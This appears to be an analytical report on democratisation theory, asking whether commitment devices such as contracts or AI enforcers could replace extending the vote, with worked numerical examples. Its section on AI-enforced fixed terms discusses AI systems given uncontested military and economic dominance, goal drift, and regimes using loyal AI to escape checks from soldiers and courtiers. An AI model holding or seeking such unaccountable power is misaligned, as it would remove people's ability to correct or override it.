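# Technological commitment devices as substitutes for democratic concessions

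## The bargain in threat-of-revolution models and why rulers' promises fail

A commitment device is any arrangement that prevents people from breaking a promise or penalises them for it. Contracts do this through the courts. Newer proposals would use self-executing programs or AI systems that control assets. The question is whether such a device could bind rulers who fear a revolt to keep sharing their wealth, so that they could stay in power without ever extending the vote. It comes from a theory of democratisation in which the rich hand over political power because nobody would otherwise believe their promises to share wealth.

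The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the theory to explain why nineteenth-century European elites extended the franchise (the right to vote) when the rich had reason to expect democracy to raise their taxes. Britain's ruling class widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% by 1927. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argued that the elite feared revolution and that the vote was the only promise of redistribution the poor would accept. Their 2001 article reached the same result from a model in which economic downturns make revolt more attractive by lowering what people give up when they take part. Their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) combined this work.

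### Two groups and two kinds of power

Acemoglu and Robinson divide society into a small, rich elite that controls the government and a poorer majority, the citizens. The elite wants no redistribution, while the citizens want a good deal of it.

In the book, political power is a group's capacity to get the policies it prefers despite others' resistance, and it comes in two forms. De jure power comes from formal institutions, as when a constitution allows the party that wins an election to set taxes. De facto power comes from what a group can do by force or disruption, whether or not the law allows it. Citizens without a vote have no de jure power, but they can sometimes organise, strike, riot or overthrow the government, as they did in Russia in 1917 and in Nicaragua in 1979.

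The theory depends on the claim that citizens' de facto power, their ability to threaten revolt, seldom lasts. A revolt is a real danger only if large numbers of people agree to take risks for a shared benefit, their organisation gathers momentum, and the rulers cannot put it down with the army. War, a harvest failure or a depression may temporarily create these conditions. A threat state is a period in which citizens are organised enough for revolt to be possible.

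### One period of the game

Acemoglu and Robinson treat politics as a game that the two groups play over and over, without end. The simplest version leaves out the vote, and each period runs in three steps:

1. Everyone learns how much of the economy a revolt would destroy if it happened now.
2. The elite set a tax rate. Everybody pays the same rate, and the government hands the proceeds back in equal shares, so the tax moves money from rich to poor.
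3. The citizens accept the tax or revolt.

In the model, a revolt always succeeds but permanently destroys part of the economy. The citizens then divide what remains equally, and the elite get nothing. No one revolts in calm periods because a revolt would destroy everything, but in a threat state the damage is smaller and citizens may be better off revolting.

The elite foresee the citizens' choice in the third step and set the tax accordingly. They set it at zero in a calm period, but in a threat state they offer the smallest transfer that will keep the citizens from revolting, if any feasible transfer is large enough.

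### Why the transfers stop when the threat passes

A revolt would give the citizens a larger share of output in every later period. A transfer today can match that only if more transfers follow, so the elite will want to promise them. But once the threat of revolt has passed, the elite lose nothing by setting the tax back to zero, and no outside agency will enforce the promise. The citizens anticipate this, so they discount the promise from the start.

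A promise is credible if its maker will still want, or be forced, to keep it when the time comes. Economists call it a commitment problem when two sides miss a bargain that would have suited both because one of them cannot make a credible promise. In this model, only the current threat of revolt backs the elite's offer. The citizens can count on transfers now and in later threat states, when the elite will again have reason to pay, but not in between.

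Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, remarks that the temporary nature of citizens' de facto power seems to help the rich but also endangers them, because citizens know the rich can dominate again after the crisis and so don't believe their offer. Citizens who can threaten revolt often are therefore easier to satisfy without the vote, since the elite will have to pay them often. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without first handing power to the workers.

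### Why the vote is different

In 1839 J. R. Stephens, a speaker for the Chartists, the British working-class movement for the vote, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question, a bread and cheese question". He meant that a working man with a vote could secure a coat, a roof and a dinner. Acemoglu and Robinson ask why he did not simply demand those things. They answer that working men would have received them only for that day, whereas the vote would let them obtain them again after the crowds had dispersed.

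Extending the vote to everyone changes who sets the tax. The typical voter is then poor, so voters choose the rate that suits the poor in every period, including calm ones. Redistribution no longer depends on the elite keeping a promise. The citizens have used a power that would have faded within months or years to obtain one that the law gives them every period. Acemoglu and Robinson describe democracy as a commitment device in this sense.

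That answer leaves the same problem unless something stops the elite from taking the vote away again, and the book gives several reasons why this is hard. People invest in democratic institutions by founding parties and trade unions, which would lose everything if democracy fell and whose members will fight for it. An elected government may also gain control of the army, which alters the balance of force. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen, but they argue that reversing a constitution is harder than reversing a tax rate.

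Extending the vote leaves the elite worse off than any other peaceful option, so they do it only when smaller concessions would fail to prevent a revolution in which they would lose everything.

Economists disagree about whether the theory explains actual reforms. The book quotes Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought in the 1832 reform, as saying that his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?*", argues that the 2000 paper misreads Grey's statements and makes errors in presenting the evidence. Other economists explain the same reforms without a revolutionary threat. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, for example, argued in 2004 that parts of the elite gain from a wider franchise because it reduces costly political favours. The soundness of the bargain's logic matters more here than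 whether fear of revolt drove any particular reform, because a commitment device would have to work by that logic.

### The two conditions

*Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu 2026), a set of MIT lectures, gives the model in compact form. The table lists its symbols, with values for the example that follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The elite's share of total income | 0.5 |
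| δ | The elite's share of the population | 0.1 |
| μ | The share of output that a revolt in a threat state destroys for good | 0.45 |
| q | The chance that any given period is a threat state | 0.1 |
| β | The weight people put on income one period ahead, relative to income now | 0.9 |
| C(τ) | The share of output that a tax at rate τ wastes | τ²/2 |
| τp | The tax rate that citizens like best | 0.44 |

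The 2000 paper uses μ for the share of the economy that survives a revolt, the reverse of the meaning here.

Without transfers, the citizens together receive a share 1 − θ of total output in each period, where θ is the elite's share. After a revolt they receive 1 − μ of that output, because the revolt destroys a share μ and leaves the elite with nothing. Revolt is therefore worth considering only if the elite's share is larger than the share a revolt would destroy (θ > μ).

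Now suppose that the government taxes at the citizens' preferred rate. Taxation has a cost, since people work less or hide income, and each further point of tax wastes more than the one before. Citizens want the rate to rise until the waste from one more point cancels what they gain from it, which happens where C′(τp) = (θ − δ)/(1 − δ), with C′ standing for the extra waste per extra unit of tax. At that rate the citizens as a group gain, in one period,

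B = τp(θ − δ) − (1 − δ)C(τp).

The term τp(θ − δ) is what the elite pay in tax minus what they get back in equal shares. The other term is the citizens' part of the waste. B is the most the citizens can gain from redistribution in a single period, so it is also the most the elite can offer them under the threat of revolution.

How much the offer is worth depends on how often the citizens will receive B. Seen from a threat state, the present period counts for a fraction 1 − β of everything to come, and the citizens receive B in it for certain. All later periods together count for β, and in those a threat state comes up with chance q. Under a bare promise the citizens thus receive B for a weighted share of the future equal to 1 − β + βq, which is the same as 1 − β(1 − q). They will accept if their ordinary income plus that share of B is at least what revolt would bring, and rearranging gives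 the first condition. A bare promise can avert revolt if

μ ≥ θ − (1 − β(1 − q))B.

With the vote, the citizens receive B in every period. The weight in front of B becomes 1, and the vote can avert revolt if

μ ≥ θ − B.

The two conditions differ only in that weight. In this model, democracy adds transfers in calm periods, while its transfer in a threat state is no larger than a desperate elite would offer anyway. A device would have to deliver the same calm-period transfers to replace democracy. When the destruction from revolt falls between the two thresholds, a bare promise fails but the vote can prevent revolt. Below θ − B, revolt destroys so little that even the vote will not prevent it.

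### A worked example

The following figures are this report's own calculations from Acemoglu's formulas and don't describe any actual country. A tenth of the population receives half of all income, and threat states occur in one period out of ten. With the values in the table, τp is 44% and B is 0.089, or 8.9% of output.

A bare promise then averts revolt only if revolt would destroy at least 48.3% of output, while granting the vote averts it if the loss would be at least 41.1%. The next table shows what each outcome is worth per person, averaged over the present and the discounted future. It assumes that a revolt would destroy 45% of output, mean income is 100, and the society is now in a threat state.

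| Outcome | Each citizen | Each member of the elite |
|---|---|---|
| No transfers and no revolt | 55.6 | 500 |
| Bare promise at the citizens' preferred tax | 57.4 | 464.3 |
| Revolt that destroys 45% of output | 61.1 | 0 |
| The vote | 65.4 | 312.3 |

A transfer at the 44% rate adds 9.9 to a citizen's income of 55.6 in the period when it is paid. Under a bare promise, that gain has a weight of only 0.19 in the citizen's average income, so it raises the average by less than 2. A revolt raises the average by 5.6, even though it destroys almost half the economy. Each rich person would much rather pay the transfer in every threat state (464.3) than live under democracy (312.3), and would rather live under democracy than lose everything in a revolt. The elite cannot make a promise that citizens would believe, although such a promise could leave both sides better off than a revolt would.

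The bare promise would work at 45% only if threat states occurred in more than half of all periods, whereas the example assumes one in ten. Patient citizens are harder for the elite to satisfy because the more they care about the future, the less weight they give to a payment made during the present crisis.

Although the vote can avert revolt at 45%, the elite are not certain to grant it. In the 2000 paper, the elite always extend the franchise in a threat state on one side of a threshold and always pay temporary transfers on the other. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected that paper, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in the *Journal of Politics*, identifies the corrected passage as the 2000 paper's first proposition. In the 2026 lectures, there is a band just below the bare-promise threshold where the elite grant the vote only with some probability, and some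 revolts happen. Citizens who expect the vote at the next crisis will accept mere transfers in this one, which tempts the elite to withhold the vote. But if the elite always withheld it, citizens would stop expecting it and would revolt. In the example, this band runs from about 44.9% to 48.3%, so 45% falls just inside it.

The example also leaves out force. In a fuller version of the model, the elite can repress the citizens in a threat state, which always works but reduces everyone's income in that period. With the numbers above, the elite would choose repression over extending the vote even if it consumed all income in every threat state. Each rich person would then average 405, against 312 under democracy, because threats are rare and democracy is permanent. So the example describes only rulers who cannot use force, or who would lose much more than income by using it. Acemoglu concludes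 that repression becomes more attractive as inequality rises, since a poorer majority would vote for higher taxes. In very equal societies, citizens have too little to gain from revolt, so in his model democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality.

### What the model takes for granted

The result depends on several assumptions. Acemoglu and Robinson mostly study Markov perfect equilibria, in which players react only to the current state, meaning whether a revolt is now possible and who now holds the vote. Citizens therefore treat an elite that broke its promises the same as one that kept them, which builds the commitment problem into the game. When Acemoglu and Robinson let citizens punish broken promises, the elite can keep power in somewhat more cases, but not in all.

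The models also assume that each group acts as one person. Citizens do not leave others to take the risks of revolt, because those who stay at home can be shut out of the spoils. The threat of revolt is therefore simpler than in reality, where fear of acting alone is a large part of what keeps people at home.

Citizens in the model care only about income. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that people may value democracy for its own sake, and they quote the political scientist Larry Diamond, who holds that democracy becomes truly stable only when people do. They reply that such preferences do not change their conclusions so long as they do not override economic ones. The assumption matters more for commitment devices than this reply suggests, because if the vote is worth only the transfers it brings, any other source of the same transfers is a perfect substitute. Citizens who also want a say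 in war, policing or schooling, or who object to being ruled, would need more than B.

In the basic model, voters get the tax they want. Real elites keep some influence under democracy through lobbying, party finance or control of the economy, and Acemoglu and Robinson show that if this influence grows too large, the vote stops being a credible commitment. In the example with 45% destruction, democracy must deliver at least 56% of B, on average, to avert revolt. Evidence on how much it delivers is mixed. Acemoglu cites a 2013 study he wrote with Robinson and two others, in which democracies raised more tax but had a much smaller effect on inequality, or none.

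The last assumption is that democracy, once granted, is permanent. The 2000 paper assumes this because excluding people from politics is hard once they have voting rights and parties. The book relaxes the assumption to explain countries such as Argentina, which alternated between elections and military rule for much of the twentieth century. In these countries, the majority also has a commitment problem. When a coup threatens, the majority would like to buy off the rich by promising lower taxes, but the rich do not believe the promise because voters will have no reason to keep taxes low once the threat has passed.

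## The case that a binding device could take the place of the vote

If a binding device could make the elite's promises of transfers believable, the elite would have no reason to extend the vote. The model's citizens, who care only about income, would have no reason to insist on it either, if the device paid them as much as democracy would.

Such a device might be a contract, a program, an AI system or a pledge like the Windfall Clause, a company's legally binding promise to give away part of any extremely large future profits. The calculation depends only on how much the device transfers and how likely it is to stop. The figures below for the example economy are this report's calculations from Acemoglu's formulas. As before, a tenth of the population receives half of all income, threat states occur in one period out of ten, and a revolt would destroy 45% of output.

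### A device that never fails

Suppose the elite can set a tax rate in a threat state and program it into a device that nobody can alter or switch off. The device collects the tax and distributes the proceeds in every later period, whether or not there is a threat. The elite keep all their other powers. They must set up the device while the threat lasts, because citizens decide before the period ends whether to revolt.

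With mean income at 100, a citizen has 55.6 without transfers and would average 61.1 after a revolt, so the device has to raise each citizen's income to 61.1. Citizens as a group must therefore gain θ − μ, or 5% of output, in every period. A tax at rate τ brings them τ(θ − δ) − (1 − δ)C(τ), which in the example is 0.4τ − 0.45τ². This reaches 5% of output at a tax rate of 15%, compared with the 44% that voters would choose under democracy.

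Citizens rejected a non-binding promise of a 44% tax because they expected to receive the money in only one later period out of ten. A tax a third as high is enough if they receive it in every period. Acemoglu notes that high tax rates are disproportionately wasteful, so a steady tax also costs everyone less than one that jumps in threat states.

| Outcome | Tax in every period | Each citizen | Each member of the elite | Average income |
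|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect device | 15% | 61.1 | 438.7 | 98.9 |
| The vote | 44% | 65.4 | 312.3 | 90.1 |

The elite much prefer the device. Output is also higher with it, because the lower tax wastes about 1% of output and the higher tax under the vote wastes almost 10%. The size of that gap depends on the cost of taxation assumed in the example. The citizens get exactly what a revolt would have given them. They lose the surplus that the vote would have brought, because the elite make the offer and the citizens can only accept it or revolt.

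In a population of 100 people, choosing the device over the vote gives the ten members of the elite 1,263 more in total and the ninety citizens 389 less. The gain would easily cover the loss, but a device that works through taxes cannot transfer enough of it. The 44% rate is already the best one for citizens, so any lower rate leaves them with less than the vote would. A device that transferred property might do better. If the elite could sign over a share of their income without anyone working less or hiding money, each citizen could have the same 65.4 as under democracy while each member of the elite kept 411. The elite could afford to offer that much, though nothing in the model would make them do so.

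The device can avert every revolt that the vote can, because the elite could promise the full 44% tax if they had to. How much they save depends on how destructive a revolt would be. If it would destroy 48% of output, promising a 5% tax would be enough, but if it would destroy 42%, they would have to promise 30%.

A device also changes the choice between concession and force. In the example, the elite prefer even the costliest repression, which leaves them with 405 each, to the vote. With a perfect device they average 439, so they would choose force only if it cost less than about 65% of income in each threat state. A device could therefore bring redistribution without violence to a country whose rulers would never have conceded the vote, which is probably the best argument for it.

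### A device that can fail

Any real device can fail. Let ε be its failure rate, the chance in each period that it stops working for good because someone captures, repeals, sabotages or seizes it. Assume also that citizens can no longer revolt once it has failed, perhaps because the rulers strengthened the army while it was working. The transfers then end permanently.

The citizens receive the transfer in the present period for certain. They receive it in the next period with chance 1 − ε, in the one after that with chance (1 − ε)², and so on. After discounting, this stream is worth as much as a permanent transfer multiplied by (1 − β)/(1 − β(1 − ε)). The most that citizens can gain from redistribution in one period is B, so they will accept the device only if

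B(1 − β)/(1 − β(1 − ε)) ≥ θ − μ.

The highest failure rate that they will tolerate is therefore

ε = ((1 − β)/β) × (B/(θ − μ) − 1).

In the example, B is 8.9% of output and θ − μ is 5%, so no tax would stop a revolt if the device's failure rate were above 8.6% per period. Below that limit, the elite can make up for an unreliable device by paying more while it lasts. With a failure rate of 5%, the tax has to rise from 15% to 25%.

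The limit is sensitive to how patient citizens are, because more patient citizens give more weight to the years after the device has gone. The example's β of 0.9 implies fairly impatient citizens if a period is a year. With β = 0.97, the limit falls to 2.4%, so the device must last about 42 years on average instead of about 12.

The test is strict partly because it assumes that citizens never get another chance to revolt after the device fails. If threat states still occurred in one period out of ten, citizens would revolt at the next one, and they could tolerate a failure rate of up to 18%. Rulers who want citizens to accept the device therefore have a reason to leave them some power to punish its failure.

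The formula also treats ε, the device's failure rate, as fixed, although the rulers can influence it. Before the agreement they want a reliable device, since an unreliable one forces them to promise a higher and more wasteful tax. Once citizens have accepted, each member of the elite would gain 61 per period if a device enforcing a 15% tax stopped working, and 105 if the tax were 25%. Rulers thus have the most to gain from breaking the least reliable devices. Anyone who defends the device view has to explain what keeps ε low when the people with the most resources would like it to rise.

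### A democracy that can fail

Democracies fail too, although the comparison so far has treated the vote as permanent. The economists Egorov and Sonin (2024) point out that Venezuela held competitive elections for decades before becoming an autocracy in this century. After thirty years of transition, many formerly communist countries are hybrid regimes or dictatorships.

The same test therefore applies to democracy, with ε now standing for the chance in each period that someone overthrows it for good. Voters always choose the 44% rate, so citizens receive B in every period until democracy fails, and they will again tolerate an ε of at most 8.6%. The table compares the two arrangements at equal failure rates. In every row, the device gives each citizen an average of 61.1, because the elite raise the promised tax just enough to prevent a revolt.

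| Failure rate per period | Tax the device must promise | Each member of the elite, device | Each member of the elite, vote | Each citizen, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 438.7 | 312.3 | 65.4 |
| 2% | 19% | 435.2 | 341.0 | 63.9 |
| 5% | 25% | 427.8 | 370.6 | 62.4 |
| 8.6% | 44% | 394.4 | 394.4 | 61.1 |

When the device and the vote are equally likely to fail, the elite prefer the device and citizens prefer the vote, though the two become identical at the limit. Which of them can prevent a revolt depends on the difference between their failure rates. If the device fails 2% of the time per period and democracy 5%, the device can avert any revolt that would destroy at least 42.5% of output, while the vote can avert only those that would destroy at least 43.9%. Between those figures, citizens would accept the device and reject the vote. If the failure rates were reversed, only the vote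 would prevent a revolt in that range.

This makes the device view easier to defend than it first appears. Its supporters need to show only that a contract or a program would be about as hard to overturn as a constitution, not that it would last for ever. They would still need to estimate how likely each is to be overturned, and a history such as Venezuela's shows only that the rate at which democracies are overturned is above zero.

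Elites can also weaken a democracy without ending it. In his lectures, Acemoglu presents a model that he and Robinson published in 2008, in which landowners spend money to increase their group's de facto power. Citizens have some power because of their numbers. This power varies at random, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it. The stronger side in each period chooses the economic institutions, such as whether workers are free to seek higher wages, and the next period's political regime.

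Each landowner spends on political influence until another unit would cost more than it returns. Under democracy they face stronger citizens, and they spend exactly enough extra to cancel the advantage, so the elite are as likely to control economic institutions in a democracy as in a dictatorship. This assumes that their money buys as much influence in a democracy as outside one. If democratic rules make it buy less, the landowners win less often and the vote does shift outcomes. Acemoglu offers a possible real case from village councils in the Indian state of Maharashtra, where Anderson, François and Kotwal (2011) found free elections with very little fraud. Landowners from the leading caste still dominated the councils, and wages were lower in the villages they controlled.

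Cases like this lower the standard a device has to meet, but they do not show that a device would meet it. Landowners who can spend their way around an election could presumably do the same with a contract.

### Rulers who bind themselves without elections

Acemoglu also works through the version of the model in which citizens punish broken promises. If the elite stop paying during a calm period, citizens revolt the next time they can. The elite must therefore weigh keeping all their income for a while against losing everything later.

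In the example economy, this threat is enough to make the elite keep a promise to tax itself at 15%. Its members would average 439 each if they kept the promise and 263 if they broke it. Such a reputational promise would do everything a perfect device does, as long as threat states came at least once in about 64 periods. If they were rarer, the elite would do better to break the promise.

A device is therefore most useful where revolts are seldom possible, and where millions of people would struggle to agree that the rulers had broken their word and to react together. A group that meets regularly can agree and react more easily, and several theories of autocracy start from this point.

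In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) imagines a ruler who lives off the revenue of an island. Challengers arrive at random, and each time the ruler needs the help of captains to win a battle. The captains fight only if they expect to be paid afterwards. After a victory, the ruler has little use for them until the next challenger comes, so he is tempted to stop paying some of them, and no outside authority can make him pay. The elite are in the same position towards the poor once a threat has passed.

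A ruler's ability to make credible promises to his captains depends on whether they talk to one another. Myerson's absolute ruler deals with each captain separately, so if he cheats one, that captain withdraws and the others never find out. Captains foresee this, so he can recruit only a small force. Myerson then considers captains who meet at a court, where even one captain's absence can alert the others. If the court is weak, a ruler who cheats any captain gets no help against the next challenger. A strong court brings him down sooner, because the captains' loss of confidence triggers an immediate challenge.

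Myerson gives an example in which the island yields a revenue of 90 and a challenger appears on average once every five units of time. An absolute ruler cannot credibly recruit anybody if rivals bring more than about 12 captains, and for a ruler with a weak court the limit is about 16. When all contenders have strong courts, each recruits 30 captains, and the winner pays them 83% of the revenue. Against rivals of that size, a ruler with a weak court would gain by cheating. Keeping the whole revenue until the next battle would be worth 360 to him, while honouring his promises to any number of captains would be worth at most 109, so no captain would join him.

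A contender for power therefore does better if he sets up a body that can depose him. Myerson proves this for all cases except those where the size of an army makes very little difference to who wins. He treats tyrants who terrorised their own courtiers, such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them. The secure privileges of the Soviet party elite after Stalin's death are closer to what the model predicts.

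Myerson thus shows that rulers can make binding promises without holding elections, and may want to. But the promises go to the people who help the ruler win and keep power. Myerson says that the contract in his model is not with the general population, and that people whom the courtiers regard as outsiders may have no protected claim.

Myerson does describe how protection could spread. If courtiers take a ruler's breach of some other obligation as a sign that he would cheat them too, his need for their trust also holds him to that obligation. A ruler who has always proclaimed his obedience to a constitution while building up his following may therefore be afraid to violate it. Myerson attributes the growth of English common law, from around 1160, to Henry II's need to assure former supporters of both sides in a civil war of equal treatment. More of the population later gained these rights.

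This mechanism is less suited to securing transfers to the poor. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the ruler's natural supporters are the rich, who pay the tax. Courtiers drawn from the rich would gain if the ruler broke his promise to the citizens, so they would have little reason to see the breach as a warning. The mechanism would work better if the ruler needed the support of the poor. Myerson observes that military competition often drove the extension of political rights, because states needed the loyalty of larger forces in wartime.

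People hesitate to build a factory that an autocrat can take. Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer argued in 2011 that a well-organised ruling party can solve this problem for its members, who invest because they could act together against a leader who tried to expropriate them. Their example was the Chinese Communist Party. Here too the promise protects a selected group, in this case people with something to invest.

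In *Accessing the State*, the political scientist Meng questions whether parties and similar institutions bind dictators as reliably as this literature assumes. She argues that they do so only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and limits the leader's discretion over power and resources. Myerson's strong court fits that description, since it binds the ruler through the captains' power to remove him. In both accounts, rulers can commit themselves without elections, but only if someone else holds power over them. A device that replaced the vote would need either a different source of force or someone who held that power on the citizens' behalf.

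### Fixed terms enforced by AI

Advanced AI might supply such a source. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the nonprofit research group Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. If they are right, a device's failure rate could be almost zero.

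The argument starts with how an institution could preserve the meaning of its terms. A written agreement leaves gaps, and once its drafters die, nobody can ask them what they meant. An AGI system could learn the agreement's purpose in detail, discuss difficult cases with the drafters, and later judge new situations. Storing several digital copies of the system would protect it from data corruption, because the chance that random damage alters most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Keeping the copies in different places would protect against a local disaster.

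Even an exact copy of the AI might not stay loyal to the terms, because it would have to learn about a changing world and its goals might shift as it learned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, give each a different summary of the situation, and compare their judgments. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more.

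The last part of the argument is that the institution could withstand its enemies. If AI systems did all of the institution's work, including its policing and defence, no one could bring it down by striking or deserting. The AI systems could also outnumber the human population and watch for attempts to build a rival force.

They briefly apply this to bargaining. People or institutions with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems enough military capability to enforce it. They write that the ability to create AI with chosen goals "could provide a solution to commitment problems". They have nations and other large actors in mind, so applying the argument to rulers and citizens extends it. The elite and the citizens of the example would then agree on a 15% tax during a threat state, and the AI would collect it from then on.

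In the example with patient citizens, a device that lasted 42 years on average would be enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that an institution could begin with enough stability for a few decades and add more over time. In this model, the device view requires only that AI could make an agreement last for a generation, which is much easier to accept than the claim that it could make one last a million years.

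Even the weaker claim rests on demanding assumptions, including that developers can build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem, though they suspect it could be solved with enough time and effort. They are less certain about solving it, and about preventing goals from drifting, than about storing information or fending off opponents. They also name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control such an institution would need.

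Citizens would also have to be able to tell what the AI would do. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers the related question of how AI systems could make believable promises to one another, and concludes that systems as opaque as today's might do so no more easily than humans.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman focus on what is feasible and say little about whether anyone would choose it. Fixed terms could go badly wrong if the people who set them chose poorly. Finnveden and his coauthors suggest that an institution might resist every kind of change except those it endorses, such as democratic voting, and they think it could probably prevent revolutions while still letting the population vote to change the system. That would protect citizens against bad terms, but it would also give them back the power that the device was supposed to make unnecessary.

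The assumption that matters most for rulers and citizens is that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. An AI enforcer that could make the elite pay against their will would have to be stronger than the elite, who would then no longer hold the highest power in the country. If the elite could still overrule it, the failure rate would again depend on their choices. The same technology would also weaken the check that Myerson relies on. Forethought notes that a regime using loyal AI systems for its essential functions would no longer face coups by the soldiers and officials it once depended on. Rulers who commanded such systems would not need captains, so they could also do without the court that had held them to their promises.

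## The case that only a transfer of power can bind rulers

An AI enforcer would have to be stronger than the elite, and the same may be true of every commitment device. Acemoglu (2003) argues in *Why not a political Coase theorem?* that people who hold political power cannot bind themselves, because nobody above them has the force to hold them to a promise. If he is right, a device can work only by taking some power away from the rulers, which is what they hoped to avoid by building it.

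### Why courts can enforce private bargains but not political ones

Under the Coase theorem, private owners will agree on the efficient outcome, whoever owns what, if the law is clear about ownership and bargaining costs nothing. Suppose a rancher's cattle eat 100 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops each year and a fence would cost 60. The fence will be built whether or not the rancher is liable for the damage, but he will pay for it if he is liable and the farmer will pay if he isn't.

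A political version of the Coase theorem replaces property rights with political power. Under this version, whoever controls the government would choose the most productive policies because there would be more to take, and a change of rulers would alter only who gets what. Acemoglu thinks this is wrong because it assumes that rulers and citizens can make enforceable contracts.

Most bargains need a contract because one side acts now and trusts the other to pay later. Private parties can rely on the state to force a debtor to pay, even when paying no longer suits him, but nobody can force the state to pay its own debts.

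The working-paper version, *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu 2002), gives an example with a ruler who can take everything that citizens produce for the market. Citizens can retreat to an informal sector that he cannot tax, but they produce less there. The numbers here are illustrative and not Acemoglu's. In the market, citizens produce 100 with effort they value at 50, so they gain 50 before tax. In the informal sector, they produce 40 with effort they value at 20, so they gain 20. Moving to the market adds 30 to the total gain, so a tax of 15 would leave the ruler and the citizens each 15 better off.

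The order of events prevents this, because citizens work first and the ruler sets the tax afterwards. Once they have produced the 100, he does best by taking all of it. Citizens foresee this and stay in the informal sector, where he collects nothing.

Citizens could try paying the ruler to leave. He would give up the power to tax, everyone would produce for the market, and citizens would send him 15 every year. But after stepping down he could not make them pay, so he expects the payments to stop and stays in power. Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem, because rulers cannot credibly promise to restrain themselves while they hold power and citizens cannot credibly promise to reward them for giving it up.

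Acemoglu's example is Korea. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that North and South had the same income per head in 1950, about $770, but that by the late 1990s the South had $12,152 and the North $1,183. Acemoglu grants that Kim Il Sung may at first have believed in central planning. By the 1980s or 1990s, however, the policy had clearly failed, and the leadership kept it because it served them better than the alternatives. The model implies that the North's citizens could have paid their leaders handsomely out of the gains from reform, but nobody could have guaranteed the payments.

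A reputational promise can work here too, if citizens would return to the informal sector for good once the ruler broke it. If he values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, keeping the tax at 30, the most citizens would bear, is worth 300 to him, against 100 from a single grab. But the risk of being replaced by a rival makes future income worth less to him, and once his yearly chance of losing office passes about 22%, he does better to take the 100.

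The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded the economics prize to Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, likewise traces the persistence of inefficient institutions to a commitment problem. Acemoglu is more guarded, writing that other factors certainly matter too and that his way of modelling commitment may not be the most fruitful. The Korean case shows that rulers pass up gains that a deal could have shared, but a missing enforcer may not have been the only obstacle, since leaders may also value power for its own sake.

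### Who enforces the enforcer

Acemoglu's argument poses a dilemma for anyone designing a commitment device. The device has to make the elite pay when they would rather not, so somebody or something must be able to take their money or hurt them if they refuse. If the elite control that enforcer, they will stop it as soon as the threat of revolt has passed. If they don't, they have lost control of the tax to whoever controls the enforcer. Adding a second enforcer to watch the first only raises the question of who controls the second. That question is an old one, and Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, restates it for artificial intelligence by asking who controls the people who control the AI.

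The elite either can stop the device or cannot, so the dilemma covers every case, but its conclusion is weaker for the case where they cannot. They would have lost the final say over one tax, but they might keep it over war, policing and everything else, and the power they lost need not pass to voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* recounts the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a woman called Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and asks him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over the cupboard but does not rule Andrea's life. A device would need the same narrow authority over a transfer, and it would also have to survive rulers who, unlike Andrea, have the means to override it by force.

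Three arrangements might give it that authority.

Several parties could share control of the transfer, so that nobody could change it alone. Acemoglu's model includes a simple version in which citizens can try to remove a ruler who has cheated, at little cost to themselves, before he enjoys what he took. Suppose both sides value next year's income at 0.6 of this year's. Honouring the tax of 30 is then worth 75 to the ruler and a grab is worth 100, so he cheats. If an attempt to remove him would succeed one time in four, the grab is worth 75 on average, no more than honouring the tax, and the promise holds. Citizens would hardly ever have to use this power, and it is far less than full democracy, but they must have it. If the elite divided control among themselves, each of them would gain from stopping the payments.

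Rulers could give citizens something valuable to keep if the payments stopped, as borrowers do when they post collateral. Oliver Hart and John Moore studied a borrower who can pocket the profits of a business. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) explains why a debt contract works well here. The borrower runs the business as long as she pays, and the lender takes control if she misses a payment, so she pays to stay in charge.

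Collateral backs a promise only up to its value to the person holding it. In one of Hart's cases, a borrower owes 80 and her business will earn 100 next year, but the lender could get only 60 by seizing and selling the assets. The borrower can therefore refuse to pay and bargain the debt down to about 60. In the example economy, the elite would promise citizens 5% of output in every period. With future income weighted at 0.9, that promise is worth 50% of one period's output. The citizens would need to hold assets worth about that much to them, such as mines or ports, and be able to stop the army from taking them.

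Workers have long had another kind of leverage over the rich, who needed them to run factories and fill armies. Carvalho describes a world in which AI and robots end that mutual dependence. He presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but very bad. A commitment device meant to last for generations would still have to allow for it.

A foreign government or international body could act as guarantor by holding the money or threatening sanctions if payments stopped, as the World Bank did with Chad's oil revenue. The rulers cannot command such a guarantor, but it may lose interest, or they may offer it a better deal than the citizens can.

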